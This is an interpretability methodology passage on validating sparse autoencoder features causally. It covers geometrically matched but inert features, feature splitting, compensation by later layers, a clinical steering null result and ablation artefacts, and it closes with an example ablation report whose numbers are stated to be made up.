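Researchers often identify a concept's feature by finding the decoder direction closest to a known or probed direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026) tests whether features matched this way pass causal tests. Its main experiments use the small artificial model mentioned earlier, which compresses 32 known concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A concept counted as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the concept's direction. The paper then presents each concept alone in 500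 samples and records whether the matched feature was ever active.

| | SAE with 4 active features | SAE with 13 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but matched feature never active | 2 | 3 |
| Cosine similarity of the inactive matches | 0.9997 and 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994 and 0.9995 |

Zeroing these five features had exactly zero effect. The audit calls them causally inert, although four of them matched the concept's direction to within 1%.

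This is because the artificial model stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE learned one decoder direction for each such line. Its encoder never outputs a negative number, so each feature was active for one concept in the pair and inactive for the other. One feature had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.9997 with both concepts in a pair, but it was active on every sample of one and no sample of the other.

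These features gave a null result when zeroed but could still steer the model. Clamping them to a negative value raised the output for the "inert" concept by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs, so the effect was very specific. Someone who ran only one of these tests could be misled, because the steering effect doesn't show that the SAE uses the feature to represent the concept, and the null ablation result doesn't show that the concept has no role in the model.

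The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of up to 77% of recovered features inert in the weaker SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run and is 17 out of all 22 matched pairs, including those below the 0.90 threshold. The counts in the table come from a later run with stricter control over randomness. Retraining also changed the number of recovered concepts considerably, so these rates are not reliable estimates for other SAEs.

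The audit included one real model, GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the feature matched to one of them was never active. Seven is too few to estimate a rate, especially since each concept's direction came from just 16 prompts. But checking that the matched feature is active on the test prompts would catch such cases, and it takes only one pass through the encoder.

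### Several features share the concept

Chanin and colleagues found that one layer 0 SAE for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", which earlier work had called feature splitting. Zeroing the lowercase feature on a prompt about "London" would have no effect, even though the model could still be using a general concept of the letter.

Splitting a concept across several features can also produce a null result on a single token. Suppose three active features contribute equally to a concept's total strength of 6, and later layers respond whenever the total is above 3. Zeroing any one feature leaves 4 and doesn't change the response, but zeroing two leaves 2 and eliminates it.

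The follow-up is to ablate the group. Chanin and colleagues identified groups by training classifiers on a few features and adding one feature at a time. They counted a new feature as part of a split if it raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This method finds features that help predict the concept, but some of them may have no causal role. It can also miss a feature that duplicates one already in the group, because the duplicate adds no predictive information. Adding features that have similar decoder directions and are active on the same tokens would help include these duplicates.

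If zeroing a group of features changes the model's behavior, the result supports a claim only about the group as a whole. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating every set of related features as a causal mechanism. Zeroing more features also raises the chance of removing unrelated content. As with a single feature, the control edit should change the activations by a similar amount. Restoring each feature alone can then show whether any of them is enough to bring back the original behavior.

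### Later layers compensate

A model can have two routes to the same output. Suppose the output is $\max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features and both are 4. Zeroing either one leaves the output at 4, but zeroing both reduces it to 0. The group ablation just described would reveal this, but only if the researcher has found both features.

A backup route is harder to find if it is inactive until the edit. Suppose a feature contributes $a = 4$ directly to the output, and a later layer adds $\max(0,\; 4 - a)$. On the original run, the later layer adds nothing and the feature supplies the whole output. When the researcher zeroes the feature, the later layer adds 4 and the output is unchanged. The ablation shows that the model can produce the same output without the feature, but it doesn't show that the model wasn't using the feature on the original run.

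To test for this, the researcher can zero the feature while freezing the outputs of later layers at their values from the unedited run. In the example, the output now falls from 4 to 0, which measures the feature's direct contribution. Comparing later activations between the two runs without freezing can show which component compensated. A drawback of freezing is that it combines an edited activation with later outputs that the model computed from the original one. It also blocks any effect that the feature normally has through those layers, so a null result with all of them frozen doesn't rule out indirect use.

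A null result may mean that later components compensated for the clamped feature, but this explanation needs its own evidence. If no later component changes to offset the missing contribution, there is little reason to prefer compensation to the explanation that the edit was too weak or the feature was irrelevant.

### A clinical null result

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing a model's internal state could correct medical triage errors. The test set had 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that called for action. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the hazards and missed 79. Nevertheless, when given one hazardous and one benign case, a linear probe on the model's activations ranked the hazardous case higher about 98% of the time.

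Basu and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 14, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and clamped the top 20 to their average strength in the cases the model had detected. The clamp corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of the 65 detections. Doubling the clamp value also changed nothing. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit through the residual stream.

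This result clearly shows that one particular method failed to correct errors, but it is very weak evidence about whether the model relies on hazard features. The experimenters moved features towards a target value and never removed them. They also chose features that distinguish hazards from benign cases. Because the missed cases were hazards too, many of these features may already have been close to the target, and clamping them would then have changed little.

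The handling of the reconstruction error makes the result even harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues describe replacing the activation with the SAE decoder's output. They don't mention an error term, a run with the reconstruction alone, or a measure of reconstruction quality. They trained the SAE on only 62,662 token activations, all from the 400 test cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on an average token. With so many active features, the reconstruction may have been accurate on those cases, but the features are much less sparse than in the dictionaries discussed earlier.

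A poor reconstruction should have changed at least a few answers by itself, yet none of the 144 outcomes changed category, even when the experimenters clamped random features. Intervention could change these outcomes, since adding a random direction at layer 23 in another part of the study changed 14 of them. A complete null in every condition is therefore a reason to check that the edit reached the model, for example by using an enormous clamp value.

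Scoring was also coarse, because Basu and colleagues looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" in each answer. Refining the scoring raised the model's original detection rate from 45% to 73%, so many of the apparent errors were answers that recommended action in other words. Basu and colleagues report the refined figure and argue that the scoring problem doesn't bias comparisons between edited and unedited runs. That seems fair for large changes, but a keyword count could miss small ones. The log-probability of a fixed answer would have been more sensitive.

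Compensation could still be the right explanation. Basu and colleagues didn't test it, and a weak edit, a coding error or a poor choice of features would produce the same result.

### Effects that don't reflect reliance

Splicing damage creates false positives when the researcher drops the error and compares the result with the original model. Even zeroing a feature can create a false positive by changing the activation's length. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the feature contributes 6 units perpendicular to everything else. Zeroing the feature leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{100 - 36} = 8$. If the next layer rescales its input to a standard length, the remaining content is 25% larger after rescaling than it would have been without the ablation, and this alone could change the output. Repeating the ablation with the later scaling factors fixed at their original values removes this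 effect.

Lamsiyah and colleagues use a three-coordinate example, based on work by Makelov and colleagues, to show a more specific way an unnatural activation can mislead. Prompt A gives the activation $(2, 0, 1)$, prompt B gives $(0, 0, 0)$, and the output is $x_2 + x_3$. The first coordinate differs between the prompts but does not affect the output. The second affects the output but is zero on both prompts. Only the third explains why the output is 1 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B.

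Suppose an SAE feature has the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with strength $\sqrt{2}$ on prompt A and zero on prompt B. Clamping it to $\sqrt{2}$ on prompt B changes the activation to $(1, 1, 0)$ and raises the output from 0 to 1, as if the feature carried the difference between the prompts. Zeroing it on prompt A while keeping the error changes the activation to $(1, -1, 1)$ and lowers the output from 1 to 0. Both results look like evidence that the model relies on the feature, but the original model never used it.

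Copying the coordinates separately exposes the problem. Copying only the first from A to B changes nothing, and neither does copying only the second, because it is zero on both prompts. Copying the third changes the output to 1. After both edits, the second coordinate also takes values it never has on these prompts, so a check for off-distribution activations could detect them. Lamsiyah and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim that trained SAEs generally behave this way.

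The choice of output measure can create a false positive too. Subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a lower logit for the correct answer may not make that answer less likely. In the aircraft experiments, Sharma also recorded how often the prediction changed and the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest competing logit. A loss of evidence for the correct class should reduce the margin.

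### A model report of one ablation

The table gives an example report for the plural-subject feature, with made-up numbers. "Preference" means the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", averaged over the test prompts.

| Line | Example entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | After plural subjects, the preference for "are" depends on feature 4,102 | Limits the claim to one behaviour and one feature |
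| Model and SAE | Model and SAE versions; layer 12 residual stream; 16,384 features, 60 active per token | Lets others repeat the test |
| Selection | Highest attribution on 200 prompts; results from 200 others | Avoids reporting a lucky choice |
| Activity | Active on the subject in 194 of 200 prompts; median strength 6 | Shows that the edit removed something |
| Edit | Clamp to zero at every position after the first; error kept | Defines the intervention |
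| Code checks | Clamping to the original value changes the preference by less than 0.01; an enormous value destroys the output | Shows that the code keeps the error and applies the edit |
| Main result | Preference falls from 3.0 to 1.8 (95% interval for the drop: 1.0 to 1.4); "is" overtakes "are" on 18 of 200 prompts | Gives the size, uncertainty and practical effect |
| Error dropped | Reconstruction alone: 2.6; with the feature zeroed: 1.5 | Shows the splicing damage and whether the effect survives it |
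| Matched controls | 100 features active on the same tokens, with similar edit lengths; largest drop 0.3 | Tests whether any similar edit would do the same |
| Unrelated predictions | Loss rises by 0.002 nats where the feature is active but number is irrelevant | Tests for general disruption |
| Natural range | Edit length is 15% of the activation's; distance from clean activations is below their 99th percentile on 196 of 200 prompts | Looks for off-distribution activations |
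| Leftover concept | Projecting out the decoder direction: drop of 1.7; removing only the concept's part of the error: drop of 0.4 | Tests whether zeroing missed part of the concept |
| Related features | Zeroing this feature and four others: drop of 2.6 | Tests for splitting and absorption |
| Label | Active on "children" and "mice"; inactive on "bus" and "glass" | Tests grammatical number against spelling |
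| Other SAEs | Drops of 0.9 and 1.1 with two other seeds; no matching feature with a third | Tests dependence on one training run |
| Conclusion | The model relies on this feature's contribution for part of its preference on these prompts | States no more than the evidence supports |

The conclusion includes the word "part" because zeroing the feature removes 1.2 of the original 3.0, while zeroing the group removes 2.6. It does not cover how the model computes grammatical number or copies it to the verb. If the main result had been zero and the projection and group results had stayed the same, the researcher should have concluded that the model uses information related to plural subjects, and that zeroing feature 4,102 alone was not an adequate test of that use.
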